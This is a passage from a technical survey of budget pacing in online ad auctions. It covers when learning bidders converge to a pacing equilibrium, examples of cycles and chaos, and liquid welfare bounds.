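There is a simpler way to state it. If all agents raise their multipliers by 1%, the same agents win the same items and every payment rises by 1%. The entries in agent i's row of the matrix therefore add up to S_i. Let C_i be the sum of the positive net responses, Σ max(P_ik − D_ik, 0), which is the part of the price effects that displacement doesn't offset. The absolute value of any number x equals 2·max(x, 0) − x, so

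J_ii − Σ_{k≠i} |J_ik| = J_ii + Σ_{k≠i} J_ik − 2C_i = S_i − 2C_i

Own-spend dominance therefore holds exactly when C_i is less than half of S_i. In the example, C_i is 45, below the limit of 50. If L never came close to displacing the agent, its D would be 0, C_i would rise to 55 and the condition would fail.

Each rival's displacement effect can offset only that rival's own price effect. If K's displacement effect were 100 instead of 45, it would exceed K's price effect by 40, but this surplus would not reduce the unoffset price effect of 30 from L.

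The condition fails most clearly when an agent wins all its goods by a wide margin. Its own multiplier then has no effect on its spending, which is determined entirely by the runner-up's multiplier. This happens in the two-good market when both multipliers are 1/2. Each agent bids 5 for the good it wins against a rival bid of 1, so the price effect accounts for all its spending and there is no displacement.

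### Why the condition makes learning converge

Consider first agents that in each step all switch to their best responses to the current multipliers. A best response below 1 uses up the agent's budget exactly. If a rival's move would change its spending, the agent has to cancel the change with its own multiplier, so its best response moves by

∂BR_i/∂β_k = −J_ik/J_ii

If no rival's β moves by more than d, agent i's best response moves by at most d times Σ|J_ik|/J_ii. In the example this ratio is 45/55, or 0.82. Because the ratio is below 1, every agent's reaction is smaller than the largest change that caused it, and the reactions to that reaction are smaller still.

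Such a map is called a contraction. If the ratio is at most 1 − γ for every agent, each step shrinks the distance between any two sets of multipliers by at least a fraction γ, where distance is the largest difference in any agent's β. There is then exactly one pacing equilibrium, and the multipliers approach it geometrically from any starting point in the range that could contain an equilibrium. With a ratio of 0.82, the distance falls to about 2% of its initial size in 20 steps. The multipliers also converge if agents update at different times and use somewhat outdated information.

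This result requires own-spend dominance only in states where the agent in question spends exactly its budget. If the condition holds in all such states, a positive γ exists because spending responses vary continuously over a closed and bounded range.

Agents that use gradient pacing may overspend or underspend before they converge, so own-spend dominance must hold over the whole pacing domain. For agent i, this domain runs from min(1, ρ_i/V_i) to 1, where V_i is the total value of all items per round. With a multiplier below this range, the agent could not spend its per-round budget ρ_i even if it won every item and paid its full bid.

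Afiouni and Kroer analyse an update of β based on expected spending:

β_i ← β_i − ε(S_i − ρ_i), clipped to the pacing domain

If no two states differ by more than d in any agent's β, then after the update agent i's values differ by at most

(1 − εJ_ii + ε Σ_{k≠i} |J_ik|) · d

as long as ε is at most 1/J_ii throughout the domain. In the example with ε = 0.01, the factor is 1 − 0.55 + 0.45 = 0.90. Clipping never moves two values further apart, so this update is a contraction too. The gradient rule described earlier adjusts μ rather than β. For small steps the argument should carry over, because the same spending error pushes the multiplier in the same direction and only the size of the step differs.

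Real agents see individual payments instead of expected spending. For them, the theorem requires impressions drawn independently from a fixed distribution and step sizes that shrink over time, such as 1/t in round t. The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the agents can reach the equilibrium from any starting point, and the squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The last-round multipliers then converge to the exact equilibrium with probability one. With a fixed step size, they would keep moving around it. The theorem gives no rate of convergence for agents who see only individual payments. In the model, agents also never run out of money and leave.

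First-price auctions satisfy own-spend dominance wherever an agent spends anything. A rival's higher bid has no price effect in these auctions, so J_ik = −D_ik. Raising the agent's own multiplier increases what it pays for every item it already wins, so J_ii = S_i + Σ_k D_ik. The own response therefore exceeds the rivals' combined response in magnitude by S_i. As a result, best responses converge to a unique equilibrium in every smooth fluid market with first-price payments.

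Convergence can still be slow in that case. Suppose an agent spends its budget of 100 and the displacement effects add up to 900. Its own response is then 1,000, so its best response moves by up to 90% as much as its rivals move.

### How much competition is enough

Afiouni and Kroer study a logit market to find markets that meet the condition. Each agent has a typical value for each of several types of item. For each impression, the log of the agent's value is the log of its typical value for that item type plus σ times a random term. This term is drawn independently for each agent from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. With σ = 1/2, values typically vary by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction.

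Under this distribution, an agent's weight on a type is its average bid raised to the power 1/σ, and its win share is its weight divided by the sum of all agents' weights on that type. With σ = 1/2 and average bids of 5 and 1, the weights are 25 and 1, so the higher bidder wins 25/26, or about 96%, of the impressions.

The ratio of the price effect to the displacement effect is then the same for every rival on a given type. It depends only on σ and the agent's own win share w:

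P/D = σ/(1−σ) · ((1−w)^(−(1−σ)) − 1)/w

| Win share (σ = 1/2) | P/D | Share of the price effect not offset |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.59 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0 |
| 61.8% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.55 | 35% |
| 86.6% | 2 | 50% |
| 95% | 3.65 | 73% |

An agent therefore satisfies own-spend dominance if its win share is below 86.6% on every type it buys, or if more than half of its spending is on types where its win share is at most 61.8%, regardless of its share on other types. Neither condition is necessary.

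If values in the two-good market varied in this way around averages in the same proportions, and the agents had equal multipliers, each agent would win 96% of its favourite good. The unoffset price effect would be 58% of its spending, so own-spend dominance would narrowly fail.

These tests apply to one set of multipliers at a time, but for convergence the condition has to hold throughout the pacing domain. A bound on win shares across the domain is enough, and it follows if every agent has enough comparable rivals on every type. A rival is comparable if its average bid, even at its lowest multiplier in the domain, is at least a set fraction of the agent's average value. With σ = 1/2, one comparable rival is enough if the fraction is 1/2, three if it is 1/4, and sixteen if it is 1/10.

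The last multiplier in this comparison can make the test hard to pass. Suppose otherwise identical agents each have a budget equal to 5% of the value of all items. The lowest multiplier in the domain is then 1/20, and the test requires 62 rivals for each agent on each type. Agents with tight budgets might converge with far fewer rivals, but this test can't show it. A large total number of bidders in the market doesn't help meet the requirement if few of them want the same items.

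The logit model also assumes the random terms are independent across agents. The item types can capture some shared interest in particular users, but the result does not cover correlation within a type. Afiouni and Kroer suggest that platforms could estimate price and displacement effects directly from the two highest bids in each auction and look for parts of the market where learning might be unstable.

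### From a continuum to a finite list of items

Own-spend dominance can't hold in the same sense for a finite list of items. Between ties, a small change in a multiplier changes prices but not winners, so every displacement effect is zero, and at a tie, spending jumps. Afiouni and Kroer therefore compare the finite market with a fluid market in which own-spend dominance holds.

Suppose the agents' spending per item in the two markets never differs by more than e, and an agent's fluid spending rises at a rate of at least J̲ with its own β when it is near its budget. Its best responses in the two markets then differ by at most ζ = e/J̲. Each step of the best-response process adds a new error of at most ζ and shrinks the old ones by a factor of 1 − γ. The errors add up to at most

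ζ + (1−γ)ζ + (1−γ)²ζ + … = ζ/γ

so the agents end up within about ζ/γ of the fluid equilibrium. Some of them may slightly exceed their budgets. Lowering all multipliers by the same percentage fixes this without changing any winner, and the result is an approximate pacing equilibrium of the finite market.

If the finite list is a random sample of m items from the fluid market, e shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, but the guaranteed bound on e is loose. With ten agents, a million items and 99% confidence, the bound is nearly a tenth of the highest possible value of an item. The theorem requires e to be at most half the smallest budget per item. If all ten agents spend their budgets, the smallest is at most a tenth of that highest value, so e must be at most a twentieth of it. Even a million items are therefore too few for the guarantee to apply.

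Anyone can run the best-response process without knowing the fluid market, and can check whether the result is an approximate equilibrium. This takes polynomial time for finite markets close enough to a suitable fluid one, so the PPAD-hard cases must mostly be markets that aren't. The finite result covers only best responses and assumes that agents know enough to calculate them. It doesn't establish convergence for gradient pacing on a fixed list of items.

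### When every win is worth the same

Fikioris and colleagues obtain a more detailed result for a simpler market. All agents value every win equally, have no other use for money and compete in first-price auctions for one item per round. Each uses the direct bid update, b ← b + η(ρ − z). With money scaled so that the agents' budgets per round add up to 1, the average price is 1 if they all spend their budgets. In equilibrium, every agent bids 1 and wins a share of rounds equal to its share of the total budget.

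The two-advertiser example works out differently under this rule. Suppose the advertisers have equal budgets, so ρ = 0.5 for each, and η = 0.1. One currently bids 1.00 and the other bids 0.95.

| | Higher bidder | Lower bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Payment | 1.00 | 0 |
| Next bid | 1.00 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 1.00) = 0.95 | 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.00 |

The agents swap bids every round, so each wins every second item and the bids never converge. The time average of the bids is 0.975, slightly below the equilibrium bid of 1. Spending averages exactly 0.5 per round.

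The agents also swapped roles under the daily rule of Borgs and colleagues, but they were stuck at half the equilibrium price. The direct update moves agents out of such a state because its adjustments depend on how far an agent missed its target, which the daily rule does not take into account. If both agents start at 0.50 under the direct update, they take turns winning from the first round, and the higher bid comes within 0.01 of 1.00 after about 75 rounds.

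For any number of agents with any budgets, the joint updates turn out to be steps of subgradient descent, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks, on a single convex function:

f(b) = ½ max_i b_i² − Σ_i ρ_i b_i + ½

Suppose agent i has the highest bid. The slope of f with respect to b_i is then b_i − ρ_i, and its slope with respect to every other bid b_k is −ρ_k. A gradient descent step of size η therefore adds η(ρ_i − b_i) to the winner's bid and ηρ_k to each loser's, which matches the agents' own updates. Agents that react only to their own payments thus act together as if they were minimising f, which is unusual in a market with several learners. The only minimum of f is where every bid equals 1.

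The standard analysis of this descent shows that all bids come within order √η of 1 after about (1/η) log(1/η) rounds. Fikioris and colleagues then show that the bids come within order η of each other, and that their average later comes within order η of 1. From then on, every bid stays within order η of 1. They note that Balseiro and Gur's result for adaptive pacing would guarantee only order √η.

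The width of the band determines how evenly wins are spread over time. Over an interval of τ rounds, an agent's payments equal ρτ plus the fall in its bid divided by η. If its bid stays between m and M, its number of wins is at least

ρτ/M − (M − m)/(ηM)

With η = 0.001, a band of width order √η allows an agent to fall short by about 30 wins, ignoring constants, while a band of order η allows only a constant shortfall. When η = 1/√T, this constant limit holds for every interval of up to about √T rounds after the initial phase. Each agent's share of wins then matches its share of the total budget over short stretches as well as over the whole campaign, which matters to an advertiser that wants to reach people steadily instead of in bursts.

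The constants in the proof are again conservative. The theorem on the narrow band requires η to be at most ρ_min⁵/667, where ρ_min is the smallest budget share. With two equal budgets and η = 1/√T, this requires more than 450 million rounds, although the example settles quickly with η = 0.1.

A stronger result holds for n agents with equal budgets. For any η below 1, they take turns winning in a fixed order after an initial phase, as the two advertisers do. They enter this pattern permanently once all bids differ and the lowest is more than 1 − η times the highest. From then on, each winner's bid drops just below all the others, and every other agent moves up one place.

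For some unequal budgets, no schedule lets every agent win at exactly regular intervals. Agents with shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can't win exactly every second, third and sixth round, because the first two would eventually need the same item. The natural goal is then a shortfall bounded by a constant. The guarantee for short intervals requires all agents to use the same rule, but even against hostile rivals, an agent still wins its share over the whole campaign, up to an error of order √T.

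## Cycles and chaos: learning that never settles

### The two-good market under the pacing rule

In the two-good market, A values the goods at 10 and 2, B values them at 2 and 10, and each has a budget of 1. Total value is highest at the equilibrium where both multipliers are 1/2. Near this equilibrium, each agent pays twice the other's multiplier, regardless of its own.

Suppose A starts with a multiplier of 0.51 and B with 0.49. A pays 0.98, which is under budget, so it raises its multiplier. B pays 1.02 and lowers its own. In the next round A pays even less and B even more, so the gap widens again.

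To see how fast, let x_A and x_B be the amounts by which the two shadow prices differ from 1, their value at a multiplier of 1/2. For small differences, the pacing rule with step size ε gives

x_A ← x_A − (ε/2) x_B

x_B ← x_B − (ε/2) x_A

Each round multiplies the sum of the two by 1 − ε/2 and their difference by 1 + ε/2. If both multipliers start at 0.52, they return to 0.5 together, but any initial gap between them grows. The rest point is therefore a saddle, meaning that it attracts in one direction and repels in another. With ε = 0.1, the difference grows by about 5% per round, and A's multiplier climbs from 0.51 to 1 in about 70 rounds.

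The agents eventually settle near the unequal equilibrium at (5/6, 1/6), where their bids for good 2 keep crossing, so A wins it in 40% of rounds. Learning has reduced total value from 20 to 16.8 per round.

### Three agents with budgets and nowhere to settle

With a third agent, there may be no other equilibrium to move to. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 each have a budget of 1 and a favourite good that they value at 10. Agent 1 also values agent 2's favourite at 2, agent 2 values agent 3's at 2, and agent 3 values agent 1's at 2. In the only pacing equilibrium, all three multipliers are 1/2. If any agent lost part of its favourite good, some agent would be over budget or would have money left despite a multiplier below 1.

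If agent 1 raises its multiplier, agent 2 pays more and lowers its own. Agent 3 then pays less and raises its multiplier, which makes agent 1 pay more and lower its own. This correction arrives too late, and each swing is larger than the last. With ε = 0.1, small deviations from equilibrium grow by about 2.6% per round and go through a full cycle in about 150 rounds. With a smaller step, the deviations still grow, but more slowly.

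Pacing multipliers can converge only to a pacing equilibrium. This market has just one, and the multipliers move away from it, so from almost any start they never converge. Budgets alone can therefore cause permanent instability, even with small steps. Yang and colleagues simulated a market of three budgeted agents that also cycled.

### Best responses that cycle

Agents can also cycle if they switch directly to their best responses. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, three agents compete for six goods in second-price auctions. Agent 1 has a budget of 60, agent 2 has a budget of 1,300, and agent 3 has no budget limit and always bids its full value. At each step, an agent switches to the largest multiplier it can afford.

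| Multiplier of agent 1 | Multiplier of agent 2 | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 1,928 | Agent 2 cuts its multiplier |
| 1 | just under 0.2 | 120 | 1,300 | Agent 1 cuts its multiplier |
| 0.49 | just under 0.2 | up to 60 | at least 635 | Agent 2 returns to 1 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0 | 1,200 | Agent 1 returns to 1 |

After the last move, both agents are back where they started. They affect each other through a good that agent 2 always wins at a price set by agent 1's bid. When agent 1 cuts its multiplier, that price falls enough that agent 2 can afford to bid its full value again.

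The market has an equilibrium, for example with multipliers of 0.91, 0.5 and 1. Agent 1 spends 60 there, but it would win the same goods and still spend 60 with a multiplier of 1. If agent 1 always takes the largest multiplier it can afford, it therefore moves to 1, which pushes agent 2 over its budget.

PPAD-hardness does not by itself imply cycling. Unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, no learning rule converges quickly in every market, but agents in a hard market might still converge after an exponential number of rounds. Agents can also cycle in markets where equilibria are easy to find, as in the last two examples, which can be solved by hand.

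### Agents with return constraints

Research on more complex behaviour has mostly studied value maximisers with a return-on-spend constraint. In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) divide each agent's values by its return target, so that the constraint requires total value to be at least total payments. Each agent bids its value times a multiplier m_i of at least 1. It may bid above its value because it can use the surplus from cheap items to buy expensive ones. In one of their examples, an agent that bids truthfully wins items worth 8 and has a surplus of 1. If it scales its bids by 7/6, it wins another item, which raises its total value to 15 and uses up the surplus.

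Let U_i be the value agent i wins minus its payments at the current multipliers. The learning rule in continuous time is

dm_i/dt = U_i(m)

An agent raises its multiplier when it has a surplus and lowers it when it violates its constraint. As with budget pacing, the agent meets its constraint on average as long as its multiplier stays bounded, even if the multiplier never settles.

Suppose there are two goods, which one agent values at 2 and 1 and the other values at 1 and 2. The rule has a saddle point where both multipliers equal 2. Each agent wins its favourite good and pays an amount equal to the other's multiplier, so dm₁/dt = 2 − m₂ and dm₂/dt = 2 − m₁. After a slight disturbance, one agent ends up winning both goods.

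Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two agents always converge to some equilibrium if their values vary smoothly and their multipliers stay bounded. Above a multiplier of 1, an agent that raises its multiplier gains only items that cost more than they are worth to it, so its surplus falls. As a result, the area of any region in the plane of multiplier pairs shrinks as the pairs inside it move. A repeating cycle is therefore impossible, because the region it enclosed would keep the same area. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem for bounded paths in a plane, the agents must then approach an equilibrium. The same argument should apply to two agents with only budgets in the fluid model, wherever an agent's spending rises with its own multiplier.

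With more agents, paths can avoid one another, so the argument fails. Paes Leme and colleagues simulate agents arranged in rings, where each agent mainly sets the price the next one pays. They borrow the idea from the repressilator, an artificial network of genes that suppress one another in a circle.

| Agents | Arrangement | Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any | Convergence to an equilibrium | Proof |
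| 3 | Ring | Repeating cycle | Simulation |
| 4 | Ring | Convergence to one of two stable equilibria | Simulation |
| 5 | Ring | Repeating cycle | Simulation |
| 9 | Three linked rings of three | Quasiperiodic motion | Simulation |

Even and odd rings behave differently because a change in one agent's multiplier reverses sign at each step around the ring. A higher multiplier for one agent leads to a lower one for the next and a higher one for the agent after that. In an even ring, the change returns to the first agent with the same sign and reinforces itself until high and low multipliers alternate around the ring. In an odd ring, it returns with the opposite sign, and the agents oscillate. The three budgeted agents above form an odd ring.

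Quasiperiodic motion combines two oscillations whose periods have an irrational ratio. The multipliers never exactly repeat, but they move regularly enough that an observer could forecast them well.

Whether the agents settle also depends on the payment rule. In a simulated market made of two linked rings, Paes Leme and colleagues charged the winner a mixture of its own bid and the second-highest bid. The agents stopped oscillating once the weight on the second-highest bid fell below about 85%. They also prove that learning converges in every market with pure first-price auctions and smoothly varying values. An agent with multiplier m_i that pays its own bid has a surplus of (1 − m_i) times the value it wins, which moves the multiplier towards 1 whatever its rivals do. However, scaling every bid by the same factor may be a poor strategy in such auctions.

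### Markets that imitate other systems

Paes Leme and colleagues also prove that a suitable market can reproduce any linear dynamical system, in which each variable changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of all the variables. The market's multipliers represent the system's variables, rescaled to stay between 1.1 and 1.9.

To make variable k slow the growth of variable i, the proof adds an item that agent i values at 2 and agent k at 1. Agent i always wins it and pays m_k, so the item contributes 2 − m_k to dm_i/dt. A positive influence is harder to build, because a higher price can only hurt the winner, so the proof uses extra variables that mirror the original ones. In the paper's worked example, a market of 6 agents and 26 items, two of the multipliers trace a circle forever. Linear systems can also be quasiperiodic, so the theorem proves that quasiperiodic motion occurs too.

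The construction is fragile because the fixed prices it needs for constant terms come from two helper agents whose multipliers must stay at exactly 2. These helpers form the two-agent market described above and are at its saddle point, so a slight disturbance would drive their multipliers apart and ruin the imitation. A seller could fix the prices more reliably by setting reserve prices (minimum prices for individual items).

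Another theorem concerns logic circuits built from NOR gates, whose output is 1 only if all inputs are 0. Multipliers of 1.5 and 3 can stand for 0 and 1. The agent representing a gate's output always wins one item, which it values at 3.3, and pays a price equal to the highest input multiplier. It values a second item at 2.2, but the reserve price is 3.3, so it wins that item, at a loss of 1.1, only if its multiplier is above 1.5.

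If all inputs are at 1.5, the agent earns 1.8 on the first item, which more than covers the loss on the second. Its multiplier then rises to 3, where another item keeps it from going higher. If any input is at 3, the agent earns only 0.3 on the first item and can't cover the loss on the second, so its multiplier falls to 1.5.

A network of such gates may contain loops. The consistent assignments of 0s and 1s to the network correspond one-to-one to the stable equilibria of the market. If the network has no loops, the agents converge to the right answer from almost every starting point. Three NOT gates in a ring have no consistent assignment, because each gate's output would have to differ from the one before it, so the multipliers keep switching. Deciding whether a network has a consistent assignment is NP-hard, so deciding whether a market has a stable equilibrium is also hard in general.

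### Chaos in continuous time

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially until long-range prediction is useless. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, use the same learning rule and constraint as Paes Leme and colleagues to build markets that imitate a known chaotic system. Their theorem covers systems of the form

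dx_i/dt = Σ_k A_ik x_k + h_i(x_i)

in which each variable has a linear part and a nonlinear function h_i of that variable alone. The variables must also stay bounded, even after a small change to the equations. The form excludes products of different variables, such as those in the Lorenz equations, the best-known example of chaos.

The nonlinear part comes from many items with different reserve prices. Suppose an agent values each item at 1. As its multiplier m rises, the agent wins the items whose reserve prices m has just passed and loses m − 1 on each. By choosing how many items to place at each price, the designer can make the agent's surplus follow any decreasing curve. If h_i rises somewhere, the designer first subtracts a large enough multiple of x_i to make the function fall everywhere, then adds the same amount back to the linear part.

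This leaves the positive influences in the linear part. The mirror variables of the earlier proof don't work here, because the change of coordinates would turn a function of one variable into a function of several. Anagnostides and colleagues instead build a negation gadget, an agent whose multiplier n stays close to 3 − m, where m is the multiplier of an input agent. The gadget has two parts:

- **An item that reacts to the input.** The output agent values it at 1.95λ and the input agent at λ. The output agent always wins and pays λm, so the input agent's surplus doesn't change.
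- **Items with reserve prices from 1.05 to 2.** Only the output agent wants these, and it values each at 1. Their number at price p is proportional to λ/(p − 1), so they reduce its surplus by λ(n − 1.05).

Together these give

dn/dt = 1.95λ − λm − λ(n − 1.05) = λ(3 − m − n)

The value of n rises when it is below 3 − m and falls when it is above, at a speed set by the constant λ. Because m keeps moving, n always lags a little behind 3 − m, but the error shrinks as λ grows, roughly in proportion to (log λ)/λ. Since n stays close to 3 − m when λ is large, a positive influence of m on another agent can then be expressed as a negative influence of n.

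The auction system imitates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit with three variables and one nonlinear component. The circuit's state loops around one of two centres and switches between them at irregular times. The auction version has six main equations, one for each variable and one for each variable's negation.

The theorem proves that the market's rates of change can be made as close as desired to those of the target system. This alone doesn't prove that the market is chaotic, because small errors in the rates can add up to a very different path. The evidence for chaos is numerical. With λ = 100, Anagnostides and colleagues estimate that nearby paths separate at an exponential rate of about 0.142, so a small error grows tenfold in about 16 units of time.

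Anagnostides and colleagues also check a geometric condition that Zbigniew Galias used in 1997 for a computer-assisted proof of chaos in the original circuit. The condition, which concerns how the system stretches and folds two small regions of starting points, implies infinitely many repeating orbits. The auction version appears to satisfy it for values of λ well above 100. However, they didn't compute rigorous error bounds for the market, as Galias did for the circuit, so a complete proof of continuous-time chaos still needs those bounds.

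### Chaos from large steps

Anagnostides and colleagues do prove chaos for agents that update in separate rounds, but only when the agents take large steps. One such rule multiplies m by exp(ηU), where η is the step size. Take two agents and two goods with values of 2 and 1 as before, and let both agents start with the same multiplier. Their multipliers then stay equal and follow

m ← m · exp(η(2 − m))

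This is the Ricker map, which biologists use to model fish populations. Its behaviour depends on η:

| Step size η | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Multipliers that start near 2 return to 2 |
| 1.10 | Multipliers can alternate between 1 and 3 |
| 1.61 or more | Proven chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke |

Li and Yorke showed that a continuous map with an orbit of period three also has orbits of every other period, and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. This set can be so small that a randomly chosen starting point would miss it, so Li–Yorke chaos need not be visible in practice. The result also requires identical starting multipliers. If the agents never let their multipliers fall below 1, the chaos disappears and the multipliers alternate between two values.

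A single agent can also behave chaotically, even with no rivals that learn. If it values every item at 1 and reserve prices are spread evenly from 0 upwards, its surplus at multiplier m is U = m − m²/2. Under the rule m ← m + ηU, a rescaled version of the multiplier follows the logistic map, x ← rx(1 − x) with r = η + 1, which is a standard example of chaos when r is close to 4, or η close to 3. The agent fails to settle because it overcorrects, and with a smaller step size η it would converge to m = 2.

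An agent with only a budget can overcorrect in the same way. Suppose every item is worth 1 to it, prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it has a budget of 0.1 per item. With multiplier α it spends α²/2 per item on average. If it adjusts after each large batch of auctions by

α ← α · exp(ε(0.1 − α²/2))

then α² follows the Ricker map. Afiouni and Kroer guarantee convergence for ε up to 1 in this case. The equilibrium at α = 0.45 becomes unstable above ε = 10, and the map meets the condition for Li–Yorke chaos at ε = 16.5, provided the agent has no lower limit on its multiplier. With a step that large, an agent that spent nothing in one batch would multiply its bids by five for the next.

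Slower learning removes this kind of chaos, but it wouldn't remove the kind found in the Chua market, which comes from how the agents interact and exists even in the limit of infinitely small steps.

### What the chaos results mean for agents with only budgets

Paes Leme and colleagues and Anagnostides and colleagues both study agents with a return constraint but no budget constraint, so their theorems don't directly apply to agents that have only a budget. The two kinds of agent still react similarly to prices. When a rival raises the price of an item that an agent keeps winning, a budgeted agent spends more and an agent with a return constraint loses surplus, so both lower their multipliers.

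The similarity may extend to the gadgets. Suppose budgeted agents use the direct multiplier update, α ← α + η(ρ − z). A clear winner pays an amount proportional to the runner-up's multiplier, which provides the negative influences. Items with well-chosen reserve prices can make an agent's spending rise along any desired curve as its own multiplier rises, which provides the nonlinear part. Negation needs only these two parts, so a chaotic market of agents with only budgets and small steps looks feasible, but neither paper constructs one.

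These constructions need agents that win by a wide margin while much weaker rivals set their prices. Afiouni and Kroer warn that budget pacing may become unstable in parts of a market with this feature. Where own-spend dominance holds throughout the pacing domain, sufficiently small steps lead to a single equilibrium, which rules out cycles and chaos. The chaotic markets are also artificial, with values and reserve prices chosen to produce particular equations, so they cannot be used to estimate how often chaos occurs in real auctions, only to establish that it is possible.

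## Liquid welfare: measuring efficiency when agents have budgets

Multipliers that settle at an equilibrium may still send items to agents that have little use for them. The usual way to judge an allocation is to add up the values of everything the agents win. Most research on auctions with budgets uses liquid welfare instead, which counts an agent's winnings only up to its budget:

liquid welfare = Σ_i min(V_i, B_i)

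V_i is the total value that agent i wins. In a per-round calculation, V_i is the average value per round and ρ_i replaces B_i. In the 100-round example, the paced agent won items worth 50 on a budget of 25, so it contributes 25 to liquid welfare.

### The most that agents could pay

Dobzinski and Paes Leme (2013), in *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, derive liquid welfare from an imaginary seller who knows every agent's values and budget. If budgets were unlimited, this seller could charge each agent almost the full value of what it receives, so the sum of values is also the highest revenue an allocation could bring in. An agent with budget B_i can't pay more than B_i, however much it values its items, so the highest possible revenue becomes the sum over agents of the smaller of B_i and V_i, the agent's value for what it receives. This sum is the liquid welfare, and it equals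 the ordinary sum of values when budgets are unlimited.

The same reasoning applies to return constraints. An agent that needs a value of at least τ per unit of payment can pay at most V_i/τ, so if it also has a budget B_i, it contributes the smaller of V_i/τ and B_i to liquid welfare.

Gaitonde and colleagues point out that liquid welfare coincides with compensating variation, a standard economic measure of how much a change is worth to people. Here the change is the allocation, and compensating variation is the amount of money that would return people to their original level of well-being after it.

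### Why the sum of values is hard to guarantee

With n agents, no truthful auction can guarantee more than 1/n of the highest possible sum of values, even if the auctioneer knows the budgets. Dobzinski and Paes Leme give a short proof. Suppose ten agents, each with a budget of 1, compete for one divisible good, and an auction guarantees at least a fifth of the highest possible sum.

- If one agent reports an astronomically high value, almost the whole sum depends on that agent. The auction must give it about a fifth of the good.
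- An agent whose true value is 1,000 could make the same report. The lie would cost it at most 1, its whole budget, which is what a thousandth of the good is worth to it. To make lying unprofitable, the auction must give this agent at least 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.199 of the good when it tells the truth.
- If all ten agents value the good at 1,000, each must get 0.199 of it, which adds up to almost two goods.

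The argument shows that no auction can guarantee more than a tenth of the optimal welfare, and an auctioneer can achieve a tenth by giving the good to a random agent for free. Budgets cause this limit because an agent that values the good at 1,000 and one that values it at 1,000,000 can both pay only 1.

Researchers had mostly responded by asking for Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. An outcome either has this property or lacks it, whereas liquid welfare measures how close an auction comes to the optimum. Dobzinski and Paes Leme give two truthful auctions that guarantee at least half of the optimal liquid welfare when budgets are public, and show that no truthful auction can guarantee more than three quarters. Lu and Xiao (2014), in *Improved Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, raised the guarantee to 1/1.618,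 or about 62%. If agents can also lie about their budgets, Lu and Xiao's guarantee falls to 1/34.

A truthful auction can't always maximize liquid welfare, because the share of the good that an agent gets at the optimum may shrink as its value rises. Suppose three agents compete for one divisible good. The first has a value of 2 and a budget of 1, the second has a value of 1 and a budget of 0.25, and the third has a budget of 1. If the third agent's value is 1.5, the optimum gives it half of the good. If its value is 4, the optimum gives it only a quarter, because a quarter is already worth its whole budget. With a value of 4, the third agent would then report 1.5 to get the larger share.

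### Capping before or after averaging

When values or bids are random, the order of averaging and capping matters. Ex ante liquid welfare averages an agent's value over outcomes and then applies the cap, while ex post liquid welfare applies the cap in each outcome before averaging.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 and wins an item worth 10 with probability 1/10. Its average value is 1, so its ex ante contribution to liquid welfare is 1. Its ex post contribution is 0.1, because the budget caps the value of 10 at 1 before averaging. The ex ante contribution is always at least as large as the ex post one.

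The difference between the ex ante and ex post measures shrinks in a long campaign with one overall budget. If the same lottery is repeated for 10,000 rounds and the budget is 10,000, total value stays close to 10,000, and ex post liquid welfare is about 0.99 per round. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) uses the ex ante version, as do most of the bounds below.

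### An equilibrium that loses almost half

Agent C values a good at 10 and has a budget of 1 per round. Agent D values it at 1 and has plenty of money. In the pacing equilibrium, C uses a multiplier of 0.1, so both agents bid 1. C wins the whole good and pays 1, which is exactly its budget. D spends nothing and already bids its full value, so neither agent needs to adjust.

Liquid welfare is 1, because C's winnings count only up to its budget. If C instead received a tenth of the good, it would still contribute 1, since that share is worth 1 to it. D could then have the other nine tenths, worth 0.9 to D, for a total of 1.9. If C's value were 1,000 instead of 10, the optimum would be 1.999, so the loss can be arbitrarily close to half of the optimum.

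Choosing a different equilibrium doesn't help. D always has money left, so it must bid 1, and C must win everything to use up its budget. This holds for both first-price and second-price payments.

### Why a pacing equilibrium can't lose more

To bound the loss, compare what each agent contributes in equilibrium with what it would contribute in the best allocation.

An agent that wins at least its budget's worth of value contributes its whole budget to liquid welfare, and no allocation could make it contribute more. Any other agent has money left, since it never pays more than its winnings are worth, so it bids its full value. If the best allocation would give such an agent more of some good, the good's equilibrium price must be at least the agent's value for it, so the value the agent misses is at most the price of the additional share.

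Adding this up over all agents, the total loss is at most the seller's revenue. Revenue in turn is at most the liquid welfare of the equilibrium, because no agent pays more than its budget or the value of its winnings. Hence

optimum ≤ liquid welfare + revenue ≤ 2 × liquid welfare

In the example, D misses out on a value of 0.9, which is less than the 1 that C pays. Lucier and colleagues describe bounding lost value by revenue in this way as a common technique in equilibrium analysis. They report that the bound of one half holds for pacing equilibria in all truthful auctions, whether bidders have budgets, return constraints or both.

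### When bids are random or correlated

The price of anarchy is the optimal liquid welfare divided by that of the worst equilibrium, so the bound of one half corresponds to a price of anarchy of 2. Kroll and colleagues calculate it for a larger class of outcomes, the coarse correlated equilibria. In these, bids may be random and correlated across agents, and agents need to stay within budget only on average. No agent can gain by committing in advance to another affordable bidding plan that doesn't depend on its rivals' actual bids.

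Such equilibria matter for learning because agents with vanishing regret approach them in auctions without budgets. But Gaitonde and colleagues showed that when agents have budgets, low regret alone does not guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal liquid welfare.

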